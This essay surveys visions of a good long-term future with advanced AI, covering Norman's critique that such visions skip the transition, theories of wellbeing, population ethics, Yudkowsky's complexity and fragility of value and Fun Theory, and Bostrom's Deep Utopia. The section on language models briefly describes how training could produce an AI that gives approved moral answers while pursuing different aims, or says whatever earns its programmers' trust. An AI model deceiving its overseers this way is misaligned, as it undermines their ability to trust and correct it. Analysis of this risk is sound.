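# What a good long-term future contains, and how pictures of it bear on the way there

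## What a good future contains and how to get there are two questions

Philosophers have written about ideal societies since Plato. In the past few decades, a smaller group of writers has asked what would make the whole future of humanity, over thousands or even billions of years, go very well. Their answers deal with what lives would contain, how many people (or other minds) there would be, who would hold power and which decisions would stay open to revision. The group includes moral philosophers, researchers who try to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, and the heads of companies that build it. Most of the recent writers expect AI to bring about the change, some within years.

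Knowing what a good future contains doesn't tell us how to get there. A couple may know exactly what house they want but not whether to sell their flat first or whether a bank will lend them the rest. Their description of the house helps a little, because it rules out some houses. But it doesn't cover the months between selling and buying, when they have no home of their own and one bad decision could put the house out of reach for good. Much writing about the future has the same gap. It offers an endpoint description, which is an account of what a good future contains without an account of how it comes about. The couple's months between homes correspond to the transition, the period between the present and a settled future.

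Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 for an imaginary island, from the Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". The word kept a hopeful sense for many reformers until the twentieth century. Then regimes that promised perfect societies killed millions of people, novelists such as Huxley and Orwell wrote dystopias in reply, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that utopian planning leads to violence. Many people who now describe very good futures avoid the word.

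### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

In the debate about AI, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom (quoted in TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala's encyclopedia entry on the term). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a less capable AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Many writers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence.

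Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value, but this definition does not specify which people. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant. Success at alignment would therefore give somebody the power to produce a good future, but would not ensure that they produced one.

In its essay series *Better Futures*, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates the chance of a good future into two parts. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, meaning any loss of nearly all the value the future could have had, such as through extinction. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe.

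### The objection

The complaint that descriptions of good futures leave out the route is an old one, and Ben Norman (2026), in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, gives it a clear recent form. Norman published the survey on 2 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It sorts hopeful pictures of a world transformed by AI into five rough groups, which overlap and can be combined:

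- Material abundance and cheap bargaining make cooperation pay better than conflict.
- Many communities live by their own ideals, and everyone has the right to leave.
- Humanity reaches a safe intermediate state and postpones its permanent choices.
- Humans strike a bargain with far more powerful AI systems and keep a bounded share of the universe.
- AI works out what people would want on reflection, and helps bring it about.

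Norman's main finding is that such visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable arrangement but skip the period in which it either comes about or fails to. During that period, AI grows more capable, perhaps by automating AI research, while the institutions and tools that would let people coordinate are still incomplete and who holds power is unsettled. Choices made then determine which future arrives, so a vision that skips this period leaves out the part people could act on.

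The abundance picture shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose that once everyone is enormously rich, nobody gains much by fighting for a little more. People would then have a reason to keep the peace after abundance arrives, but before that they may have a reason to fight, since whoever is ahead when the new order settles could fix its terms. Norman calls this a "last scramble" for position. The same facts that make the endpoint stable could make the approach violent, and describing the endpoint in more detail would not reveal that.

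The idea of a bargain with AI runs into trouble even earlier, because it is unclear why a superintelligence that could take everything would agree to leave humans a share. Humans might have leverage while they still control whether to release it, or the AI might want a reputation for keeping its word with weaker parties. But people would also need to know that it meant to honour the deal, and they would have little reason to trust its offer unless they could read its mind. Norman points out that if they could do that well enough, they could probably build an aligned AI and skip the bargain. "Bargain" may also be the wrong word for an offer that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse.

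An account of what is good can be correct without being a plan, just as a doctor's account of health can be correct without including a treatment. The objection does count against anyone who offers such an account as guidance, as many of the writers do. Norman says that the survey draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and neighbouring circles in analytic philosophy, so it is weak evidence about utopian thought in general. Some utopian thinkers, most obviously Marx, had a great deal to say about transition and much less about the endpoint. Norman also concedes that transitions are very hard to reason about, which is probably why most people skip them.

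Norman makes a related criticism of company leaders, who usually describe AI going well in terms of cured diseases, clean energy and less work. Norman sees these gains as a baseline worth fighting for, but doubts that the world would stop there. Somebody would push for further changes. Status would stay scarce however rich everyone became, and people would still have to settle who governs.

The survey offers one practical suggestion, which is to build better tools for forecasting, reasoning, negotiating and enforcing agreements. These would help under nearly every vision, so people can work on them without knowing which vision is right. This is a sensible default, but it isn't a full plan for reaching a good future.

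### Destinations and processes

Some visions describe an end state, such as a bargain that fixes forever which parts of the universe belong to humans. That vision succeeds only if the settlement comes about. Other visions describe a process, which Norman calls a "generator", that is expected to produce good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Examples include a world of many communities that people have a right to leave, and an intermediate state in which people keep thinking. Neither specifies what people will end up doing with their freedom.

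The difference shows most clearly when someone proposes to make a decision permanent. People who are confident they know what a good future contains will want to rule out the alternatives, since any left open could lead away from it, while people who trust a process will see ruling them out as the failure itself. Norman prefers processes because they guard against our not yet knowing what to aim for. Many moral beliefs that people once held with confidence now look monstrous. If a mistaken set of values spread across the universe, nobody would be in a position to correct it, whereas going slowly means a delay.

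A process vision does not by itself escape the objection about transition. A right to leave needs an enforcer strong enough to restrain the most powerful party, and no such enforcer exists at present. Somebody has to build it during the dangerous period, against the wishes of those it would restrain. The process starts working only once the enforcer is in place, so the question of how to get there applies to it as much as to any golden city.

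Process visions also require something permanent, because a rule against making permanent rules only works if it is itself permanent. Norman partly answers this by pointing to constitutions, which are hard but not impossible to amend. That lessens the paradox, but a rule that is hard enough to change is permanent in practice.

### Why describe good futures at all

If how to reach a good future is the more urgent question, one might set aside what it contains and concentrate on avoiding disaster, since people agree far more readily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, reports first reacting to visions of better futures in much this way, but later came to think that steering requires some thought about the end goal. Norman gives three reasons for describing good futures.

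One is that people can reason backwards from a good outcome to the decisions and institutions that might lead to it. Avoiding catastrophe is too loose a guide, since a huge variety of futures avoid it. The forum question *Are there any semi-detailed future scenarios where we win* compares this to a ship on an unknown sea, whose crew may dodge every reef and still sail the wrong way. The questioner wants to read about the path to a good future, having had trouble picturing one. That request points to a weakness in Norman's reason, which is that backward reasoning needs a chain of steps between the endpoint and the present, and most visions lack those steps. The benefit is therefore mostly unrealized for now.

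Another reason is that survival may leave most of what is possible unrealised. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of Forethought's two quantities, the chance of survival and how much of its potential a surviving future achieves. If, to use invented figures, the first is 90% and the second is on average 20%, the product is 18%. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it only to 20%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%. This comparison depends on the second figure, and someone who thinks any surviving civilisation would do nearly as well as possible has little reason to worry about it.

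The last reason is motivation. Norman writes that dwelling on catastrophe can paralyse some people and that a clear aim can keep them working, but gives no evidence of how many people this describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, a project that encourages hopeful stories about technology, is based on a similar belief that good visions are scarce and that they both guide and motivate people. A hopeful picture could also make people complacent.

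### What makes a life go well

Anyone who calls a future good relies on some idea of wellbeing, or what is ultimately good for a person. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* calls his scheme "now-standard" and argues against it, but most of the literature still uses it.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives you whatever experiences you value most, such as writing a great novel, without you ever suspecting that you are plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely experience doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly because of this objection. A hedonist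 can reply that pleasure is easiest to get by caring about other things, so our attachment to real achievement may be a useful habit rather than evidence that achievement is valuable in itself. People in a civilisation with mature technology might actually have the option of using such a machine.

Desire theories, also known as preference satisfaction theories, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They can explain what has gone wrong for someone on the experience machine who wanted to write a novel, because that person has not written one. But people can want the wrong things, or want too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life outside. The usual fix is to count what people would want if they were fully informed. But John Rawls imagined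 a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others take the case as proof that the theory fails. Proposals to have an AI work out what humanity would want on reflection face both problems on a vastly larger scale.

According to objective list theories, several things, perhaps including knowledge and friendship, are good for people and do not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. Critics find this elitist and ask why a thing should benefit someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some defenders answer with a hybrid theory, on which an item on the list benefits only people who also enjoy or want it. Others add autonomy to the list. No theory of wellbeing by itself gives anyone the right to impose it, and one can think that most people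 live badly while holding that nobody may force them to live better. Designers of ideal societies have sometimes failed to separate what is good for people from what may be forced on them.

### How many lives

Futures can also differ in how many people live in them. Theories of wellbeing do not settle how to compare a small population with excellent lives to a large one with ordinary lives, which is a question for population ethics. The total view ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, which is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example of 100 people at wellbeing level 10 and 200 people at level 5. Each world totals 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view.

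A third world has 200,000 people at level 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. Its total is 2,000, so the total view ranks it above the other two. The total view implies that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Defenders of the total view reply that people's intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable and that a life barely worth living is still worth living.

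Critical-level views avoid the result by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of each life. Their formula is N × (Q − α), where α is the level a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. With α set at 2, the three worlds score 800, 600 and −398,000, so the crowded world now ranks last. But on the same formula, adding 100 people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers the value of the world by 100. Adding 10 people at level −5, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it by only 70. On this view, then, it is better to add the ten miserable people than the hundred, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

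Adjusting α does not help much. *Population axiology* explains that a low critical level allows a vast population with lives just above it to outrank any paradise, which is close to the repugnant conclusion. A high critical level makes the sadistic conclusion worse, because it counts even fairly good lives as losses. More generally, mathematical results show that no theory of population can satisfy every principle that people find compelling, and Greaves concludes that choosing a theory means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

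The choice between these views greatly affects how we value possible long-term futures. If total wellbeing is what counts and civilisation could last for billions of years, extinction would be an enormous loss. A happy humanity that stayed on one planet might also be a poor result compared with what was possible. A critical-level view gives less weight to population size and could rank a galaxy full of mediocre lives below an empty one. Others, following the philosopher Jan Narveson, favour making people happier but are neutral about creating new happy people, so they do not consider the absence of future generations a loss in itself.

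### Where the accounts differ

On Norman's reading, many arguments about which future to aim for are really about other questions, such as which dangers to fear most. Someone who mainly fears that AI will put terrible weapons in many hands will tolerate concentrated power, while someone who mainly fears a permanent tyranny will want power spread out, even if that brings some disorder. It also matters whether attack or defence will have the advantage, and whether there are moral truths that a sufficiently able mind could discover.

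Accounts of a good future start from different places. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes a future that keeps many human values, and has also proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want. Bostrom asks what people would live for if machines did all the work. The philosopher William MacAskill would aim for an intermediate state from which people could choose well later. Others hope for many societies under shared rules, or for enough abundance to make cooperation easy, while defenders of piecemeal reform would drop the ideal and remove the worst present evils. These writers disagree about whether a decent future captures most of the possible value or hardly any of it, and about whether knowing the ideal helps anyone choose the next step. Some choices may also become permanent early, and a good arrangement may not survive competition from a worse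 one.

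## Many values at once: Yudkowsky's account of a future worth living in

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the list of things that make a life go well is very long, and that a powerful AI working from a slightly incomplete copy of it could lose nearly everything of value. He developed this view in blog posts between 2007 and 2009, and then tried to describe a future that would satisfy the whole list.

### Complexity of value

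Complexity of value is the claim that no short set of rules captures what people care about. "Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas the shortest program for a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the record of the tosses. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this idea to AI, arguing that an AI's goals would need to contain a great deal of information if it had to act well without learning anything further from people.

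Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and it ends with "etc." The list could be shortened if people wanted some items only for the sake of others, such as freedom because free people are happier. To test this, Yudkowsky asks what an agent that cared only about happiness would do. A weak agent might give people more freedom to make them a little happier, but a powerful one would have better options, such as keeping a vast number of brains at maximum happiness with no freedom at all.

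He also imagines someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The person objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a real relationship a good one. Each of the person's answers adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

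These examples make the claim plausible but don't prove it. Yudkowsky also expects it on mathematical grounds, because most strings of data don't compress. There are 256^1000 possible files of 1,000 bytes but only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one file in 10^24 can shrink by ten bytes. (Yudkowsky says fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but is the bound for saving ten bits.) This would make the claim nearly certain if human values were a file picked at random, but they may not be like one. Tables of planetary positions fill volumes yet follow from a few laws, and perhaps values do too.

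Yudkowsky accepts that knowledge has a simple core. Preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence works almost everywhere, which is how brains that evolved to find fruit could later discover general relativity. He denies that values have such a core, and the best reason to agree with him is how they arose. Natural selection gave our ancestors separate drives because each helped them leave descendants, but people now pursue the objects of those drives for their own sake, as when they enjoy sex with contraception. Values that arose this way have no obvious reason to follow from one principle. A hedonist can still reply that this account describes what people want, and that only pleasure is good for them.

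The claim applies only to instructions that state what to aim for. It does not rule out a short instruction to find out what people want. Yudkowsky's own proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly an instruction of this kind.

### Fragility of value

Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out one part of what people value can ruin most of the outcome. Values could be complex without being fragile, just as a long recipe with one spice missing usually still makes a decent dinner. The usual comparison for fragility is a phone number. If you dial nine of a friend's ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% like your friend. *Complexity of value* supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing part was the requirement that somebody be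 conscious.

In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), a mind has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it as far as it can reach, until the end of time. A second mind has the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends but has done neither, much like someone on Nozick's experience machine. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky is not sure this third kind of mind is possible.

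Yudkowsky would count a future as good even if it contained strange beings with pleasures we can't imagine, trading goods we wouldn't recognise. But he argues that such a future will come about only if something aims at it. If the most powerful agent aims only to make paperclips, it will not produce beauty by accident. The mistake would be permanent, because once no one with our values has any power, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back."

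Yudkowsky says that more than one value is critical in this way, though not every value is. How many are critical is a matter of judgement, and readers of the post disagreed. One compared value to a tower, which falls when it loses one of four beams but might stand after losing one of twenty-five. Another didn't accept that the endlessly replayed experience would be worthless. Someone who holds both hedonism and the total view should probably agree with that reader, since a universe full of the best possible experience would contain an enormous amount of wellbeing. Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow if the value of a future were a product of several factors, so that a single zero made the total zero, but the examples appeal to intuition and don't establish that value works this way.

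Another reader accepted that a badly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe if pursued relentlessly, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. With many competing agents, no single mistaken goal would shape everything. Fragility in Yudkowsky's sense is therefore mainly a danger of concentrated power, though competition might destroy good things in other ways.

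### Would any capable agent get bored?

Critics of the boredom example point out that boredom is useful. An agent that does science, builds spaceships or mines gold can get stuck on a mediocre method, so any capable agent will tend to try new things. On this view, boredom needs no special protection, because almost any mind able to take over the universe would develop it.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) answers that an agent that explores only as a means to something else will stop when the expected gain is less than what it gives up by exploring. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 100 paperclips a year and has a million years left. If it spends a year looking for a better method, it gives up 100 paperclips. If the search has a 1% chance of adding one paperclip to each later year's output, the expected gain is about 10,000, so the agent should search. Once the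 easy discoveries are gone, the chance might fall to one in 100,000. The expected gain is then only 10, so the agent should stop looking and use its best method from then on.

Human boredom follows a different, odd rule. People don't tire of breathing or of thinking, but they do tire of the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour. They want a steady supply of new things to learn, at a level somewhere between breathing and thinking, and they want it for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines aliens without this wish. Their lives never vary, because they play the most exciting level of the most exciting game over and over, for ever, while unconscious machines search efficiently for a better one.

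In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens a medium chance of sharing human boredom and a carelessly built AI a low one. A reader complained that these estimates had no supporting arguments. Others thought that evolution might favour minds that never stop exploring, since a rule to always explore is simpler than a rule for when to stop. Rivals would also keep changing the problem, so searching for better methods might always remain useful. Exploration could well last longer than Yudkowsky allows, but a person or machine could keep searching without anyone leading the varied life he wants to protect.

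A more serious objection is that people differ in how much novelty they want. The first reader to comment on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the new *Final Fantasy*. Some people would rather have an AI remove their boredom than have it rebuild the universe to keep them interested. If people differ this much, a future that gave everyone the amount of novelty Yudkowsky wants would suit many of them badly.

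### Language models that talk sensibly about values

Until recently, human values seemed too complex for anyone to write down and so impossible to give to an AI. Then language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, began to give sensible answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether this should change the minds of Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about the problem of giving human values to an AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits fairly well.

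Barnett claimed that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI thought, because there was now a system that could tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an average person could. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people. One defender of the argument said that if someone had found a hundred-line program that judged outcomes as well as a person does, we would have concluded that human values were not very complex. The defender described GPT-4 as a looser version of that program.

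GPT-4 does not refute complexity of value as a claim about information. The model is far longer than a hundred lines, and it learned about values from people, whereas *Complexity of value* explicitly concerns an AI that gets no further data from humans. But the step from "too complex to write down" to "too hard to get into a machine" is now weaker. Yudkowsky had written that specifying worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule by hand to recognise pictures of cats, which he called impossible. By 2016 computers could recognise cats well because they had learned from examples.

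The main reply is that knowing values differs from acting on them. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty well. Training could produce an AI that answers moral questions correctly because correct answers earn approval, even though its own aims differ. *Complexity of value* warned in 2016 that if an AI produced seemingly correct moral answers with no clear source, it was more likely to have learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it. Barnett agrees that understanding is not the same as caring. His argument covers only the problem of choosing something worth aiming at, which Soares, in the discussion under the post, counted as less than a fifth of the whole.

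MIRI's defenders were unconvinced even on that part. Soares took up the example of a woman in labour who needs to get to hospital when the car has a flat tyre, and denied that such questions had ever been the hard part. One participant recalled predicting, in 2021 or 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Barnett's supporters answered that the relevant comparison was with what MIRI had expected in 2007. Another participant thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would endorse after a great deal of reflection, which a language model may not supply even when it supplies the first.

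If a powerful AI acts on GPT-4's judgements by searching hard for the future GPT-4 would rate highest, it may find one that GPT-4 rates wrongly. GPT-4's good answers about flat tyres are poor evidence of how well it would judge futures unlike anything in its training. This is the fragility claim again, which ordinary conversation hardly tests.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes a stronger claim about conduct. He says GPT-4 might be faking, but a simpler explanation is that alignment carries over to new situations much as other learned behaviour does. He adds that this doesn't show that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. Forum users had asked about fragility and language models as early as April 2022, before GPT-4. In January 2025 someone was still asking whether the "hidden complexity of wishes", Yudkowsky's phrase from 2007, was a solved problem.

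### What Fun Theory asks of a future

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's attempt to list the many values that make a future worth living in. He published it as a series of posts in December 2008 and January 2009, and *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses them into advice for authors and futurists. In many of the laws, he identifies a flaw in a familiar vision of paradise.

Yudkowsky's first law is to picture an ordinary day in the life of someone who has had time to get used to the imagined future. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to a hungry peasant, but perhaps not two months later. This rules out the popular picture of Heaven. A reader who had spent two years at Bible college objected that the Book of Revelation does not describe the saved as singing hymns for ever, and that the singing comes earlier, during the apocalypse, but the law still applies to the popular picture.

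Another law is that the future should offer people better challenges instead of less work. Drudgery should go, but people need difficult things to do, and the challenges have to grow as people get cleverer, because cleverer people get bored faster. This rules out a world in which machines do everything and people play games. Yudkowsky imagines programmers making those games easier and easier, until the player just stares at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He does think some goals matter more than the challenge of reaching them. If you had spent twenty years trying to cure cancer and an alien offered you the cure for thirty dollars, he says you should take it. But curing cancer is a goal people can finish, so it can't occupy a civilisation for ever.

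Lives should also keep improving, in ways that people look forward to without knowing exactly what is coming. A utopia with nothing left to improve fails this test, however pleasant it is. Plato's ideal city fails badly, because its guardians must resist innovation even in music.

A related law is that people should be able to do things for themselves, with their own minds and bodies or with tools they understand. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played their own music. Many technological utopias instead offer more and more buttons that do things nobody understands, and Yudkowsky thinks people living in them would grow weaker.

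One of Yudkowsky's laws protects people's control over their own lives. Nobody, however kind and competent, should arrange people's lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to plan them. This counts against B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), in which planners design a community by engineering its members' behaviour. Yudkowsky suggests carefully choosing stable rules that are the same for everyone, without steering individuals. Norman would call this part of his utopia a generator, because it doesn't specify what people will do.

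Yudkowsky also thinks people should not have to share a playing field with vastly superior minds. He rejects C. S. Lewis's Narnia for this reason, along with the Culture, the rich and free society in Iain Banks's novels, where superintelligent machines overshadow the humans. He suggests either keeping such minds well away from human affairs or changing people so that being unnecessary doesn't bother them. He generally advises changing people's surroundings before altering their minds, because we understand minds so poorly.

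More choice isn't always better. In John C. Wright's Golden Oecumene, people live among pleasures so tempting and dangerous that a single lapse can ruin a very long life. Yudkowsky would put difficult locks on such options, so that anyone who could open them would probably understand the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the law about control, because someone has to decide which options get locks.

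According to one of the later laws, a better world should shock us at first. Benjamin Franklin would find parts of the present horrifying, and Yudkowsky attributes this to progress since Franklin's time. A reader asked how anyone could know that. Some of what would horrify Franklin may actually be bad. Shock is weak evidence that a future is good or bad, so the law is more useful to novelists than to anyone judging a proposed future.

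Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all the laws at once as an exercise for the reader, and the conflicts between them suggest that this is hard. The laws also reflect one person's taste. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) used the list as a template for objections, and the title suggests that some laws of fun apply only locally.

### Ngo's catalogue

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made his own long list of ways the future could be better than the present. He divided it into individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole. The first part overlaps with Fun Theory, and includes Yudkowsky's idea that people should have a justified expectation of pleasant surprises. It also covers long life, new kinds of happiness, and freedom from the worst suffering, for animals as well as people.

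Ngo gives far more space to relationships than Yudkowsky does. He points out that most people say other people make their lives meaningful, while writers on radical technology tend to discuss happiness, intelligence and lifespan. His future would abolish loneliness, teach people how to be good friends, and let friendships last for centuries. Yudkowsky also warns against artificially perfect romantic partners, and notes that our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, in which more people could be the best at something. Ngo says more about status, which not everyone can have at once, and suggests that people measure themselves against smaller communities with different ideas of success.

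The part on humanity as a whole includes an end to war, a better understanding of ethics, and enough coordination to stop populations from growing until most people live at subsistence level. Such coordination is close to a condition for keeping a good future once we have it, a subject Fun Theory barely covers.

Ngo is also more willing to leave questions open. He doesn't know whether a good future would have more privacy or less, whether people should merge their minds, or how far humanity should let its values drift. He is even unsure about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which Yudkowsky firmly rejects. Ngo says the items don't add up to a single story.

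Ngo doesn't explain how to reach the future he describes either. He worries that material progress may make social life worse, because people who need less time to earn a living can become more isolated and spend more effort competing for status. If so, the wealth in the first part of his catalogue could undermine the relationships in the second. He says he doesn't know how to solve this.

### What Yudkowsky says it is for

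Yudkowsky gives three reasons for doing Fun Theory, two of which appear on the LessWrong page *Fun Theory*. The first is that if nobody can imagine a future that anyone would want to live in, people may lose the motivation to work for one. The second is that the theory helps answer religious arguments that the world's evils exist to make us free and self-reliant. Yudkowsky's reply is that we can describe a world that would be better even for self-reliance, so no benevolent designer made this one. The third reason concerns AI. Going through the details of a good life shows how many things it depends on, and therefore how little of value would remain if an AI with more or less arbitrary goals remade the galaxy.

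None of the three is a plan, and he doesn't offer the theory as one. It doesn't cover who should build the AI or what should happen in the years before it exists. His view of value does imply that people should not hand over control to anything whose values they haven't got right, since they may never get it back. But this is a warning against one kind of step, and a detailed picture of a good future adds little to it. Yudkowsky even warns that vividly imagining a much better world can weaken a person's interest in the real one. He advises people to think vaguely about the hopes of the future and specifically about the horrors of the past, and to spend most of their time in the present.

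## Life when no work is needed: Bostrom's solved world

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is an imagined letter to present-day humans from one of their possible future selves. The writer asks readers to recall the best moment of their lives, perhaps a conversation on a terrace at night or a piece of music, and to remember wondering why life can't always be like that. The writer says that routine dulls the moment within an hour or so, and that their own life compares to it as the sun compares to the word "sun" in yellow ink.

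The letter urges people to use technology to make three changes. The first is to defeat disease and ageing, because seventy years is barely enough to get started. The second is to enlarge their minds, since there may be whole kinds of value they can't perceive, as a deaf person can't hear music. The third is to raise their wellbeing by reworking the parts of the brain that produce suffering, but carefully, because every emotion has a function. The writer admits that politics may be decisive but gives no advice on it, and in the 2020 version offers "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap".

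### How much better could life be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later turned this appeal to memory into an argument. He thinks most pictures of utopia are too small, because they show the present with its problems removed. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which apes considering whether to evolve into humans list having plenty of bananas as an advantage. They are right, but they miss nearly everything else about being human. A picture of indescribable bliss avoids that mistake but gives people very little to want. Carlsmith suggests starting instead from the best moments people have had and asking what lies further in the same direction.

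Some moments are far better than ordinary life, so life can be at least that good. These moments happen in people's brains and bodies, and take them in a direction they care about. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at no more than some hundreds of metres a second. None of these figures is near a physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels, and people differ from ants by changes in size and structure that are small by the standards of physics. Carlsmith concludes that minds could go much further in the good direction than any human has. He thinks we basically know this, though he doesn't call it strictly proven.

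People do have wonderful moments, but that doesn't show that anyone could live in one for a year. The evidence also consists of memories, and both Bostrom and Carlsmith say that people soon forget what these moments were like. Everything beyond the best human moment is extrapolation. The facts about neurons suggest that much larger minds are possible, but a mind could grow a thousandfold without its life getting a thousand times better, or any better past some point. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are small, so that people can't care much about anything far deeper or more intense than what they have now.

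The argument makes it reasonable to expect that lives could be much better than today's, but it gives no way to tell how much better. Carlsmith compares the difference to that between being asleep and being awake, which is a guess. He doesn't want people to spend much time designing utopia now. He would rather they protect the chance of reaching it and leave the design to a wiser and safer species.

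### Five kinds of utopia

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do all day if they developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth and technology it brought. The book takes the form of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, and a dean cuts off the last one before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia, each more radical than the one before. Most earlier utopias were shallow, as Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review*. People in them still face scarcity and illness, but the government shares things out fairly and everyone gets good health care. A woman who runs before work in such a society has safe streets and a good doctor, but she still needs the exercise.

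In a post-scarcity utopia, people have all the food and running shoes they could want. Medieval peasants dreamed of such a place, the Land of Cockaigne, where the sky rained cheese. Cuthbertson points out in *AI and the meaning of life* that a full fridge and a delivery app come close to Cockaigne.

In a post-work utopia, machines do every job better and more cheaply, so the woman can run at any time of day. People could still want things they can't have. In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom gives Greenberg the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both, but neither could get a bigger yacht by working, because nobody would pay for human labour. Greater wealth alone has reduced work much less. Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would soon hardly need to work, but Bostrom estimates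 that they work perhaps 25% less. They have used most of the gains to buy more, partly to keep up with their neighbours.

The next stage is a post-instrumental utopia, in which no practical purpose requires human effort, even outside paid work. Tiny robots condition the runner's muscles while she sleeps, so she no longer needs to run to stay fit. Finally, in a plastic utopia, people can alter their bodies and minds however they like. She could feel the pleasure of a long run, and presumably pride at having finished it, without running.

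### When leisure loses its point

According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the easier problem. Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture, in which people learn to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and food, and schools prepare them for leisure instead of work. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for* suggests existing models, including aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired. Many people already live without jobs and don't seem to find it unbearable.

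"Deep redundancy" is a harder problem because it affects leisure too. Many hobbies serve a practical purpose, even though people usually think of them as done for their own sake. Running keeps people healthy, and study gives them knowledge, which an AI might one day put straight into their brains. Shopping gets people things they like, but an AI might be better at choosing them. If these activities lose their practical purpose, they may also lose some of their appeal.

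Parenting is the example most people will resist. Bostrom thinks an AI could eventually make a perfect substitute parent, and that you would then be "slightly harming" your child by raising it yourself. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes a nanny that is endlessly responsive and even has the right flaws. Bostrom's argument assumes that good care benefits a child equally whoever provides it. But a child who wants her father to read her a story may lose something if a machine reads it instead, even if the machine reads better. Bostrom allows exceptions of this kind, such as a drawing that a child makes for its parents. Parenting may include many more of them than he suggests, though probably not routine tasks such as changing nappies.

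### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The simplest is pleasure. He told Greenberg that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing", and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried what mature technology could provide. Our runner could feel as good all day as she ever did on a run, without feeling worse afterwards.

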